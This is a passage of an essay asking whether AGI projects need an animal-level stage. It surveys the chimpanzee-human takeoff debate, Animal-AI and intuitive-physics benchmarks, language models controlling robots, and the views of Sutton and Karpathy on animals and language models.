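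When researchers later gave the same tests to 18 macaques and baboons, the monkeys did about as well as the apes. Moravec would have put monkeys and apes at different points on his scale, and their brains differ greatly in size. Either the difference between them matters less than their brain sizes suggest, or the tests are too coarse to detect it. In both cases, a laboratory whose robot matched a chimpanzee's score could not tell from the tests whether the robot had reached the level of an ape or only that of a monkey.

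The study makes ape-level intelligence look less useful as a separate stage for an AGI project. A system with the abilities of a two-and-a-half-year-old child would already match a chimpanzee on these physical tasks, so a team following child development would reach that level along the way. The team would also have to build the social learning that apes mostly lack. If Herrmann and colleagues are right about where human abilities come from, social learning is the most valuable part, and an artificial ape would not include it.

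### What the gap between chimpanzees and humans means

Yudkowsky saw the gap as a sign that small changes in design can produce enormous gains. He wrote in 2002 that one human has "a tremendous advantage relative to six chimpanzees", even though the chimpanzees have at least as much brain tissue in total. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he developed the point by comparing stages of human evolution. If each improvement in intelligence needed exponentially more selection than the last, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* might have taken ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it did not. He admitted this version of the argument was greatly oversimplified but thought a more careful analysis led to roughly the same conclusion.

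Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in a 2018 essay that chimpanzees are well adapted to forest life but were not selected for usefulness in science, engineering or office work. Natural selection steadily changes the traits it currently favours, but other traits can change abruptly as a side effect. AI developers select their systems for usefulness at every step, so Christiano expected usefulness to grow much more smoothly in AI than it did in evolution.

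*Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a post assessing Christiano's argument, restates it as the claim that human progress would have been far less abrupt if evolution had always selected for the ability to accumulate culture. This requires that fairly simple changes could have made chimpanzees, or some earlier animal, much better at learning from one another, and that evolution did not select for those changes because they brought no immediate benefit. That is plausible, because apes did much worse on Herrmann's social tasks than on the physical ones. But the argument also depends on AI developers noticing the equivalent changes promptly. If they miss a simple and powerful improvement for years, just as such changes may have gone unselected for millions of years, AI's usefulness could still jump when somebody finds it.

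Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made a related point in the 2021 conversation. He had once been fairly convinced by the argument that AI would advance suddenly because humans had. He changed his mind after studying the details, because part of the human rise came from a sharp shift to culture that would not recur in AI training. He argued that our ancestors would have developed more gradually if an older intelligent species had been around to teach them. AI systems have such teachers, since people can supply whatever the systems lack. Yudkowsky answered that the arrival of culture was one example of a threshold, and that AI would probably pass others that nobody had predicted. This is possible, but it gives no reason to expect a threshold specifically between ape-level and human-level systems.

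They also disagreed about a machine with a chimpanzee's general intelligence that specialised in science. Ngo thought training could make such a system better at research than many people long before it was generally intelligent. Yudkowsky found this hard to imagine. They were arguing about GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Later models have done original mathematics, which seems to favour Ngo. But if these models are already well beyond a chimpanzee in general intelligence, they are weak evidence about his hypothetical machine.

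The dispute affects how much an ape-level milestone would be worth. If Yudkowsky is right, an artificial ape might be almost useless by itself but only a small change away from something extremely capable. Its builders would learn little about the next system by studying it, and a plan to pause there and sell the results would make no sense. If Christiano is right, a system with an ape's general intelligence could already be valuable, because its developers would have selected it for useful work. But it would then be good at different things from an ape, so comparing the two would reveal little about its progress. Both views give a project some reason to avoid making an ape its target. The best remaining reason to build one is Moravec's argument that engineers can improve a working creature step by step without fully understanding it. That argument depends on the artificial ape being close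 to a human in design, not only in test scores.

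## Experiments that give AI systems the tasks animals solve

Since 2019, researchers have been giving machines tasks from animal and infant psychology. None of these machines was developed from an artificial dog or ape, so if they can do the tasks, a project can get an animal's abilities without building an artificial animal first.

### Turning an animal test into a machine test

In the cylinder task, an experimenter puts food inside a transparent tube placed side-on to the animal. The animal sees the food straight ahead but can reach it only through an open end. If it goes directly for the food, it bumps into the tube, so it has to hold back and briefly move away from the food to go around. Detour tasks, which researchers have given to dingoes and other animals, use a barrier instead of a tube.

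*The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020) describes tests like these rebuilt in a simulated arena called Animal-AI, which contains walls, ramps, tunnels and food. The AI system receives an image of what is in front of it and can move forwards, move backwards or turn. It passes a test if its total reward is above a threshold, which the designers usually set so that it must collect as much food as possible within a time limit.

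Passing a test is weak evidence of the ability it is meant to measure if there is an easier way to get the food. A real animal might follow a scent, but the simulation has none. Heading straight for the food should fail in a detour test, and Crosby and colleagues checked this with a program that compared the colours on the left and right of its view and steered towards food and away from danger. It passed 72.5% of the tests in simple Y-shaped mazes but none of the detour tests. An animal or program could also memorise a route. Psychologists guard against this by varying the layout and often by counting only an animal's first attempt. Animal-AI has three versions of every task, and the organisers of its first competition kept the tasks secret.

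A psychologist testing a dingo can assume that it can walk, recognise food and want it, but a new program may do none of these. The testbed therefore includes introductory tasks that check whether a program can find food in a nearly empty arena. If it can't, failing a detour task isn't evidence that it lacks self-control.

### The 2019 competition

Sixty teams spent four months training agents for the Animal-AI Olympics. The organisers then tested the agents on three versions of each of 300 tasks. Beyret and colleagues wrote in *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) that nematode worms could solve some of the easier tests, that only animals such as crows and chimpanzees had solved the hardest, and that people scored close to 100%.

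The table gives the percentage of tests passed in seven of the twelve categories. The averages include only the agents that beat the simple colour-following program overall.

| Category | Colour-following program | Average agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y-shaped mazes | 72.5 | 76.3 | 88.4 |
| Detours | 0 | 17.5 | 31.1 |
| Mazes with several arms | 7.4 | 30.5 | 51.9 |
| Working out where unseen food must be | 0 | 14.3 | 25.9 |
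| Support and gravity | 40.7 | 30.6 | 44.4 |
| Object permanence | 0 | 8.0 | 25.6 |
| Tool use | 0.8 | 3.4 | 9.5 |

Chicks a few days old can keep track of an object that has gone out of sight, but the best agent passed about a quarter of the object permanence tests. On the support and gravity tests, the average agent did worse than the colour-following program. Many agents did not recognise food in the top half of their view, probably because they had trained mostly with food on the ground, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they could predict where a falling object would land.

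Most teams used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards. The winning team also gave its agent a small reward for moving upwards, so that it learned to look for ramps. These agents had no language and learned by looking for food, so they were closer to crude artificial animals than to anything a project aimed directly at human-level cognition would produce. Their results support Moravec's view that animal abilities are hard to build, but they don't show what happens when a project skips animal-level modules.

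### Children in the same arena

Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, turned 40 of the tasks into an online game and compared 52 children aged 6 to 10 with 30 of the competition's agents. The median child earned 63% of the available points and the median agent 35%. Both groups did about equally well at finding food in the open and choosing between visible rewards. The children did much better on detours, working out where food must be and object permanence, although they had twice as long for each task. Both groups did badly at using tools.

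The children also scored far below the near-perfect scores that Beyret and colleagues had attributed to people, although at least six children solved each task. The game itself may have been part of the difficulty, since a child who cannot get a virtual ball out of a virtual tube might easily do it with a real ball and tube. The comparison with animals is even less exact, because the animals solved physical versions of the tasks and never played the game.

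Voudouris and colleagues found signs that the agents relied on shortcuts. The agents' scores on a simple food-finding task changed sharply when the walls, floor and ceiling were in unusual colours, which should not matter to anything that knows how to find food. Another piece of evidence is much weaker. Two detour mazes differed only in their starting positions. Compared with an earlier maze, the agents did significantly differently on one of them but not on the other, yet the p-values were nearly the same, at 0.03 and 0.05.

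### Language models in the arena

Language models are a better test of the direct plan, because their developers started with human language. In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro three attempts at each of the same 40 tasks. Each model received a picture of the arena and replied with a short script, such as an instruction to turn 90 degrees and go forward ten steps. It could also write down its reasoning.

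The models had some success on the two easiest levels and almost none on most of the others. Children did better at every level, and the models never outperformed the ten best agents from the competition. Mecattaf and colleagues then added a worked example to the instructions for the first three levels. This made little difference overall, though GPT-4o improved enough on the third level to reach the lower part of the children's range.

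The way the models had to steer may explain much of this. A model received one picture after each script and nothing while the script was running, so it could miss food it passed halfway through a full turn. Models often lined themselves up almost correctly, went slightly past the food and had to turn back. They were also limited to 30 scripts per task. Children could adjust their course continuously, and they would probably miss a lot of food too if they had to steer by sending written instructions.

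*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) recreates published laboratory tasks for rodents in text characters. The models get no explanation of the task and have to work it out from rewards, as a rat would. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, scored well below approximate figures for rodents, especially when they had to navigate or keep track of what had happened earlier in a trial. But one model's score ranged from 20% to 57% depending only on the interface settings, so a score below a rodent's is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability being tested.

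The models that Mecattaf and colleagues tested are more than two years old, and nobody seems to have published a rerun with the leading models of 2025 or 2026. Newer models are clearly better at controlling bodies. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra beat all 40 robot-control programs on one leaderboard, although it succeeded in only 22.5% of its attempts, and *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) calls the model a clear leap but not the endpoint. The near-zero scores of 2024 are therefore not a reliable estimate of what today's language models can do in the arena.

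### Learning physics from video

In a video test, the model doesn't have to steer. The method comes from research on infants, who tend to look longer at events that violate their expectations. Researchers show a model two videos that are identical except that something impossible happens in one of them, such as a ball rolling behind a screen and never coming out.

*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) used this method on V-JEPA, a network that Meta trained to fill in missing parts of ordinary videos. Its encoder turns video into a description more abstract than pixels, and its predictor fills in the description of what is missing. In the test, the predictor described what should come next, and the researchers measured how far this was from the encoder's description of what did come next. They called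 this error "surprise". V-JEPA got a pair right if the error was larger for the impossible video, so guessing would give 50%.

V-JEPA scored 98% on the IntPhys benchmark, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. On the object permanence part of IntPhys, a version of V-JEPA averaged 86%, while untrained networks with the same design averaged 51%. Training on just 128 hours of video was enough to beat chance. These are best-case figures, because the researchers chose the length of video context that gave each model its highest score. V-JEPA did no better than an untrained network on some properties, including solidity, the principle that objects cannot pass through each other.

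Garrido and colleagues concluded that a network can acquire knowledge of objects without designers building it in. V-JEPA acquired something like object permanence without a body or an earlier animal-level stage. However, it learned from video. In the same study, two multimodal language models, which accept video but learned mainly from text, did little better than untrained networks. A project that starts with language could not count on object permanence as a side effect, at least with the models of that time.

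### A harder test

V-JEPA's score of 98% left little room for improvement, so some of the same researchers helped to make a harder benchmark. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,416 realistic simulated videos that test four principles: objects continue to exist, keep their shape, move along continuous paths and do not pass through each other. The videos come in sets of four. In two videos from one set, a ball rolls straight down a clear path or changes direction when it hits a brick. The other two swap these movements, so the ball passes through the brick or changes direction with nothing in its way. A model gains no advantage from finding one movement easier to predict, because each movement is possible in one video and impossible in another.

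The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Chance is 50% on IntPhys 2.

| | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos-4B, a video prediction model | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| People | Not given | 96.4 | 92.4 |

The models had an advantage on the main set because the researchers ran most of them about a dozen times and reported the best result. People saw only ten ordinary videos beforehand, and the human score is the majority judgment of three viewers.

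Part of the drop from the original benchmark may be due to limited memory. The new videos last about ten seconds, their cameras move, and objects stay hidden for longer. Some of the prediction models can process only 16 frames at a time, so they either lose the beginning of an event or use frames so far apart that objects appear to jump. This is still a limitation, because a predator needs to remember hidden prey for longer than a second or two. But more memory might fix it, without any change in how the model learns about objects.

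A shortage of video doesn't fully explain the gap either. V-JEPA 2 trained on more than a million hours of it, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, while a child has been awake for fewer than 10,000 hours by its second birthday.

Internet videos may be the wrong training data, since infants do not learn about objects from them. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) trained a smaller V-JEPA on footage from head-mounted cameras worn by children aged 6 to 36 months. Early in training, they tested it on 150 pairs from another benchmark. It was right on 66 pairs when they averaged its error over the whole picture and on 71 when they counted only the error where the impossible event happened, both less than half. Further training increased the error in that location but improved accuracy only modestly.

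Video from a child's viewpoint is therefore not enough, at least for this network and this amount of footage. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), which also used IntPhys 2, argues more broadly that visual data may not be enough. The child who wore the camera was also reaching, dropping and crawling, and could see what each action did. Motamed (2026) describes the underlying disagreement over whether a system can come to understand the world by predicting what happens next or must also interact with it. Brooks built Cog on the view that interaction is necessary.

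### What the prediction error measures

These results depend on treating a larger prediction error as a sign that the model has detected something impossible. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) tested this assumption with videos of a simulated ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. In each case, the ball stopped at the height of the platform in one video and kept falling in another. Stopping is normal on the platform but impossible over the gap.

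V-JEPA 2's average error was higher for stopping in both cases. That is correct over the gap but wrong on the platform, as one would expect if the model predicts sudden stops poorly and takes little account of what is underneath. Using a single error threshold for calling an event impossible, Hristov and colleagues measured 81% accuracy over the gap and 27% on the platform. A researcher who tested only the gap would have concluded that the model understood support.

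This means that a score is much more informative if the test makes the same movement possible in one setting and impossible in another. But it doesn't discredit V-JEPA's success on the original IntPhys, which also uses sets of four videos. And the platform tests solidity, where the first V-JEPA had been weak too.

Prediction error also responds to changes that have nothing to do with physics. *LeWorldModel* (2026) introduces a later network of the same type, whose error rises when an object jumps to another place. But in *Two Actions from One State* (2026), which tested it in a simulated two-room world, its error rose only 1.3 times as much for a jump as for a change of colour. A new network, which had learned to compare the results of different actions from the same starting point, responded 7.5 times as strongly to the jump as to the colour change. These are very simple worlds, but the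 result gives some support to the idea that a system learns things by acting that it does not learn by watching.

A model may also contain physical information that its prediction error does not reveal. Hristov and colleagues trained a simple classifier on V-JEPA 2's internal descriptions of IntPhys 2 videos. It identified which of four visual styles a video had 98% of the time, but distinguished possible from impossible events only 58% of the time. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), a more elaborate classifier reached 78% with V-JEPA 2 and 61% with its successor, V-JEPA 2.1. Those figures are not comparable with the untrained tests above, because the classifier was trained on labelled examples, but they do not show steady progress from one version to the next.

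### Training for the missing ability

*PhyDetEx* (2025) reports that models that describe videos in words tend to call any video plausible. It attributes this to their training, which included hardly any impossible events, rather than to a lack of capacity to recognise them. Two newer models did better than larger, older ones, which fits that explanation.

If it is right, developers can train for the ability directly. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, made 1.5 million training examples about object permanence and solidity, along with a 300-question exam on which people rated 14 video-generating models. A model they trained further on the examples became the best in its category. Such training can add a component that a direct plan left out, and it takes little effort, certainly less than building a complete animal-level system.

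It also makes later successes harder to interpret. A model trained on a million artificial scenes with screens and rolling balls may have learned how objects behave, or only how benchmark designers tend to build such scenes. Models can also answer from remembered facts instead of what they observe. In *QuantiPhy*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate physical quantities from more than 3,300 combinations of video and text, and found that they relied more on remembered knowledge than on what the video showed. For instance, a model might estimate a typical speed for a car regardless of how fast the car in the video was moving.

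The Animal-AI tasks have been public since the competition, so a current model could have trained on them. Meta FAIR's public leaderboard, *Physical Reasoning from Video*, partly addresses this problem by keeping the answers to the held-out part of IntPhys 2 private. There seem to be no published scores on either benchmark for the strongest general models of late 2026, which might score higher than the models tested in 2025.

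### The embodied Turing test

Each of these tests isolates one ability. Zador and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, proposed testing AI systems on an animal's whole way of dealing with its surroundings. They objected that Turing's game tests conversation but not the skills of perception and movement that people share with other animals. In their "embodied Turing test", an artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees. Each species would have its own test, and they wrote that no AI system was close to passing.

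This is nearly a definition of the animal stage, so a project that skips that stage would expect to fail. Whether that failure matters depends on the animal. A household robot needs some of what a squirrel knows about surfaces and distances, but no human job requires a beaver's ability to build a dam with its teeth.

*A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) compares newborn chicks with artificial agents on the same recognition tasks. The chicks were raised in automated chambers that controlled everything they saw, and the agents were raised in virtual copies of those chambers. Almost all the chicks learned to recognise an object from new angles, while the agents tended to recognise only particular views of it.

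Most comparisons between animals and machines leave open whether a difference comes from the learner or from its experience. Giving the chick and the machine matching chambers removes much of that doubt, and it also prevents the machine from succeeding through a huge training set. But this method addresses how chicks learn, and a developer who can use a million hours of video has no practical reason to limit a system to a chick's experience.

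*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes a stricter test, in which a machine's internal representations must match recordings from human or animal brains as closely as its behaviour matches that of humans or animals. Such a test would be useful to a project that followed Moravec's plan, which needs machines that resemble animals internally. The extra requirement is mostly irrelevant to a project that aims directly at human-level cognition, as long as the machine can do the task.

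### Comparing the two routes

Crosby and colleagues called animal tasks a natural stepping stone towards humanlike intelligence. This is a claim about the best order in which to develop abilities, and testing what a system can do cannot show whether that order is best. Building a language model may still be the quickest way to a machine that reasons, even if the model fails a detour task. If it passes, practice on animal tasks might still have helped it learn to reason sooner.

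An experiment to test whether AI systems should learn animal tasks before language would need two copies of the same network, trained with the same total amount of computing. One copy would train on animal tasks until it could do them reliably, then on human language. The other would train only on language. If the first copy ended up better at reasoning, or learned a new physical task much faster without doing worse on other tasks, the animal stage would have been worth the computing it used. The experiment would be small compared with a frontier training run, and it would test the value of starting with animal tasks more directly than another comparison with crows or children.

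## What language models and robots in use show

Nobody seems to have run that experiment, but language models amount to a very large version of its second half, since developers trained them on human language without an animal stage. Their record shows how far a system can get that way, but not whether an animal stage would have got them there sooner.

### Why developers started with text

Developers of language models generally had different reasons from the early projects for skipping animals. Their method worked better the more text and computing power they gave it, and the internet supplied the text. Among the early projects, Brooks was short of time, Goertzel wanted a system that ordinary people would teach, and Yudkowsky thought designers could improve on evolution's order.

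OpenAI worked on robots early but wound down its first robotics team in 2020, Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*. Wojciech Zaremba, one of the founders, later explained that there was little robot data to learn from and that other methods offered a more efficient path to AGI. OpenAI might have continued if robot data had been as plentiful as human-written text, so its decision doesn't imply that perception and movement are unimportant.

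A language model begins as a network with billions of random settings. In training, it assigns a probability to every possible next word, or part of a word, in a passage. The training program then adjusts the settings slightly to make the real next word more probable, and repeats this over trillions of words. Knowing grammar and stock phrases is enough to predict much ordinary writing, but it helps little in predicting the last line of a calculation or the name of the murderer in a detective story. A network that predicts those well has probably learned to do some of the calculating or follow some of the clues.

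A language model learns from the products of human thought without first acquiring the abilities that evolved before it. A mathematician needs a brain that took hundreds of millions of years to evolve, but a proof may be only a few pages long, and the model can learn from those pages. Developers then train the model further by trial and error, often on problems where a program can check the answer. Most now also train it on images.

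### Proofs and freelance work

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes where the method came from, and OpenAI denies his claim, but the dispute is about credit, not whether the proof is correct.

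On 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026) describes how the model constructed spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. Animals have never needed to navigate a four-dimensional sphere, so it's hard to see what an animal-level stage would have added.

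Mathematics may be a special case, because a model can practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. The Remote Labor Index tests a wider range of work. It contains 240 projects, worth $144,000 in total, from 358 freelancers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human evaluators compare each AI result with a paid professional's and count the projects on which the AI did at least as well.

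The best system scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Out of 240 projects, that is an increase from six to about 99 in just over a year. Fable 5.1 had scored 17.9%, so more than half of the increase came with version 5.2.

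The best system still falls short of the professional on nearly six projects in ten. The index also covers only work that can be delivered online. It suits the standard that Voss and Ng now use, an educated remote worker, but leaves out the roofer's helper and the dishwasher on Nilsson's list.

### Cars, a robot dog and housework

Driving is one of the few physical jobs that machines already do for the public on a large scale. Waymo's driverless cars give more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, Waymo found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. But on 11 November, California barred the cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding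 back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept running on city streets.

A car that tries to get around the patrol cars has presumably detected them. It seems not to have understood what police mean when they block a road, and a dog wouldn't understand that either. If so, the car lacked knowledge of human customs, but its steering and obstacle avoidance, the skills Brooks built into his first layers, were working. Waymo's cars show that a machine can acquire an animal-like skill without an animal stage. But they are narrow systems trained for one job, so they provide little evidence about whether a general system would acquire it.

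Anthropic tried something closer to a general test with a commercial four-legged robot. In the first stage of its Project Fetch, in August 2025, employees with no background in robotics worked on the robot dog with Claude's help. @IT's *AIがロボット犬を自律操作 Anthropic「フィジカル・エージェンティックAIの時代に入りつつある」* (2026) describes the second stage, in which Claude Opus 4.7 did the work itself. People connected a laptop, typed the first instruction and approved its commands. Claude quickly worked out how to connect to the robot's sensors, wrote much less code than the human team that had used Claude, and was at least as efficient on the tasks it completed. But playing fetch was harder for it than writing the software, and it still struggled to nudge a beach ball gently back to the starting point.

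Robots for the home are further behind. ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck*, a report from the Conference on Robot Learning in Austin in November 2026, found real gains in hardware and test scores that only an expert would notice. Machines that can do a wide range of physical tasks without special programming were still a long way off, and roboticists disagreed about how to build them. One roboticist had told ChinaTalk the year before that even finishing a general-purpose robot brain would be only about 20% of the way to having an effect on the world.

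An industry has grown up to supply the data that Zaremba described as scarce. ChinaTalk spoke to Maniformer, a company founded in February 2026 that already has more than a million hours of recordings. It pays people in China about $12 for each usable hour of housework done with special grippers, and rejects much of what they send in, sometimes because they worked too fast. Developers of language models got their text almost free, because people had written it for other purposes, but nobody had been recording the forces and finger positions involved in folding laundry.

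### Language models in control of robots

Many roboticists now start with a language model and then adapt it to control a robot. According to ChinaTalk, the leading approach is the vision-language-action model, or VLA. Developers take a general model that accepts images and text and train it further to produce movements, mostly using recordings of people operating robots by remote control. This reverses Brooks's order, in which language would be added last, to a robot whose body already worked.

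Some researchers leave out the extra training too. In an early example from 2024, cited in *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), Kwon and colleagues had GPT-4 produce detailed movements for a robot arm, though it needed separate models to locate objects. Several tests of newer models have used *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark with 42 simulated tasks for a pair of robot arms and 18 tasks for real robots. GPT-6 Astra beat the leaderboard's robot-control programs on the simulated tasks, with a success rate of 22.5%. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* reports that the model controlled the arms directly, over 2,100 trials.

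In *Fewer Tokens, Better Action*, Si, Bi and colleagues (2026) more than doubled that score to 51.6% without retraining the model. They wrote a small library of geometric commands for the arms and let Astra combine them into short Python programs, which could check whether a step had worked and try again if it hadn't. Astra saw only the ordinary camera images. Anthropic has since reported 64.9% for Claude Fable 5.2 in its own tests.

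Si and colleagues give an example from another simulation in which a language model made up for a lack of physical skill. Astra had to turn on a stove and put a moka pot on it, but dropped the pot. It fitted a plane to the lid, used this to work out how to turn the pot upright, and set its base over the burner. Astra used geometry, an ability that appeared very late in human history, for a job that people do by sight and feel and that any ape could do with its hands.

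This doesn't work for every language model. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) describes a reasoning model that, before any robot training, succeeded in only one of 540 RoboDojo trials. In that trial, it stacked blocks.

Even Astra is much better at some physical tasks than at others. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) reports that it successfully followed directions through simulated buildings 92% of the time and found a requested object 82% of the time, though with long detours. When it controlled a robot hand directly, it struggled to coordinate the fingers. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) likewise says earlier tests showed strength in understanding what a task means and weakness in precise control.

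Longer household jobs are also difficult. In Si and colleagues' tests on simulated household tasks, Astra, which could also call on a controller trained for robots, completed 86.7% of the basic tasks but only 39.4% of those that combined several. Failures compound across steps, so if each step had an independent 86.7% chance of success, a job with six or seven steps would succeed about 40% of the time.

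Speed and cost are further obstacles. An Nvidia team tested Astra on RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tasks, without training it on robot data. The table gives the results reported in unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026). The specialised model's 51.0% success rate comes from the public leaderboard, not Nvidia's own tests.

| Controller | Success | Speed or cost |
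|---|---|---|
| Astra, working through a long coding session | 74.8% | About $36.40 per completed task |
| Astra, choosing movements directly | 66.3% | About 18.6 seconds per decision; $1.96 per completed task |
| Best specialised robot model on the leaderboard | 51.0% | Not given |
| Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, a robot model | 36.8% | Milliseconds per decision |
| π0.5, a robot model | 28.0% | Milliseconds per decision |

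A delay of 18.6 seconds before the next movement is workable in a simulator, which can be paused, but it is too long to catch a falling cup. One task in the top row costs as much as Maniformer would pay for three hours of human housework.

Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, raised a related objection in Infobae's *OpenAI disolvió su equipo de robótica* (2026). He still sees a need for small specialised models on the robot's own computer, because language models are slow and run on distant servers. A robot built that way would resemble the hybrids of 1991, with fast control underneath and a reasoning system on top, but its developers would have built the reasoning system first.

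Language models can already help build the animal-level modules. The Decoder's *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents* describes eight pairs of real robot arms, each with an AI agent that read research papers, rewrote the training code and shared whatever worked with the other agents. The arms reached up to 99% success at tasks such as cutting a cable tie. The agents were less reliable at moving from simulation to reality. All three coding agents tested learned to push a T-shaped block into position in simulation, but two of them failed with a real block.

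OpenAI has organised itself around this approach. It rebuilt a robotics team in 2024, and at the start of 2026 its researchers expected to base their work on video models such as Sora. According to Shao, they then found that general models, including Astra, could control robots directly, and the company moved the team's members into other groups. OpenAI was also under pressure to cut its losses, so the decision is weaker evidence than a test result. The company still hopes to show a humanoid in 2027.

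Brooks warned that symbols learned without a body would not fit a robot's cameras and motors. These results show a better fit than he expected, since a general model with no special robot training outperformed models trained on robots. Si and colleagues also trained a small language model by trial and error on just 45 simulated tasks, which raised its success rate on unfamiliar tasks from 18.8% to 44.1%. But the model was learning to combine movements that engineers had already programmed. Brooks's warning still holds up fairly well where the movement itself is hard, as when a robot's fingers turn an object.

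### Sutton's squirrel

Richard Sutton, who helped invent reinforcement learning, thinks language models start in the wrong place. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a September 2025 interview (*Richard Sutton*) that if we understood a squirrel, "we'd be almost all the way there to understanding human intelligence". He called language "a small veneer on the surface".

Sutton's main argument is that a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen. An animal does something, sees the result and adjusts. He said that predicting text gives a model no goal in the world and no way to find out whether its answer was right. An unexpected reply doesn't change the model, because it has stopped learning by the time people use it. He also denied that animals, including infants, learn by copying examples of correct behaviour, since nobody shows a baby how to move its eyes.

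Patel objected that models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so they must in some sense have the goal of solving the problem. Sutton replied that a system can plan in mathematics because the rules are already known, but it has to learn from experience how the physical world behaves.

That reply works quite well for the Navier–Stokes proof, but not for the freelance projects. There are no fixed rules for what a client will accept, and a system with none of a squirrel's abilities now matches the professional on about two in five of them. Sutton could answer that much of this work resembles things people have already put online, which may be true, but so does a lot of human work.

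His point about continual learning is stronger. Patel agreed that all mammals seem to learn throughout their lives and that AI systems lack this ability. Language models partly make up for it by using information from the current conversation and by keeping notes, but in most of them the network itself stays fixed.

By 2026, Sutton had started a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he called language models an amazing scientific breakthrough and put language at "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". He gave no method for the estimate, but a quarter is more than the word "veneer" suggests. He also argued that squirrels think abstractly, because they always get into the bird feeder.

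Sutton said there that AI had no examples of a system that learns a model of the world and then plans with it. This is too strong, because DeepMind's MuZero learned to predict what mattered in Go and Atari games and planned using those predictions. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models whose abstract concepts the system discovered itself, which is easier to defend.

Oak Lab follows a twelve-step plan that Sutton helped write in 2022. Each step is an ability, and the lab doesn't plan to build an artificial squirrel. Step two is a network that can keep learning without losing what it already knows. At present, updating a whole model on one new example can damage its earlier knowledge. Sutton wants to give each connection its own learning rate, so that most barely change, and to keep adding random units so that the network doesn't run out of variety. He treats animals as "a source of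 inspiration but not constraint". His squirrel argument is therefore about components, and an AGI project could accept it without building any animals.

### Karpathy's ghosts

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, replied to Sutton within days in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025). He agreed that animals do not learn from examples of correct actions and that language models depend heavily on human data. But he doubted that a squirrel shows what learning from experience alone can do, because a squirrel does not start from nothing.

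Karpathy's example was a newborn zebra, which can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes. It couldn't do this if it began by moving its muscles at random, as an untrained reinforcement learning system does. Evolution produced most of the ability and encoded it in the zebra's DNA. AI developers can't repeat evolution, but they can train a network on text from the internet, which Karpathy called "our crappy evolution". This gives the network a useful starting point, and developers can then train it by reward.

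This is a good explanation of how a project can skip the animal stage and still succeed. The project needs a substitute for the information that evolution put into animals, and text is one. Text is weakest on manual skills, which people rarely write down, and this is consistent with Astra's trouble with fingers.

Karpathy described the resulting systems as ghosts, imperfect copies of what humanity has written, and animals as a different kind of intelligence. He thought developers might make the ghosts more like animals, or the two might stay as different as planes and birds. In an interview that October, he said developers should be making them more animal-like (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to notes by cussid-huaz in *Animals vs Ghosts*, he restated his view in a 2026 talk but allowed that it might be "a little bit of philosophizing".

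The contrast may be partly overstated. Karpathy said in the same interview that animals use reinforcement learning for motor skills but not for tasks that require intelligence. Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, replied that humans seem to use it for intelligent tasks too, because assuming so makes their behaviour easier to predict. If he is right, the reinforcement learning late in a language model's training resembles human learning more than the word "ghost" suggests.

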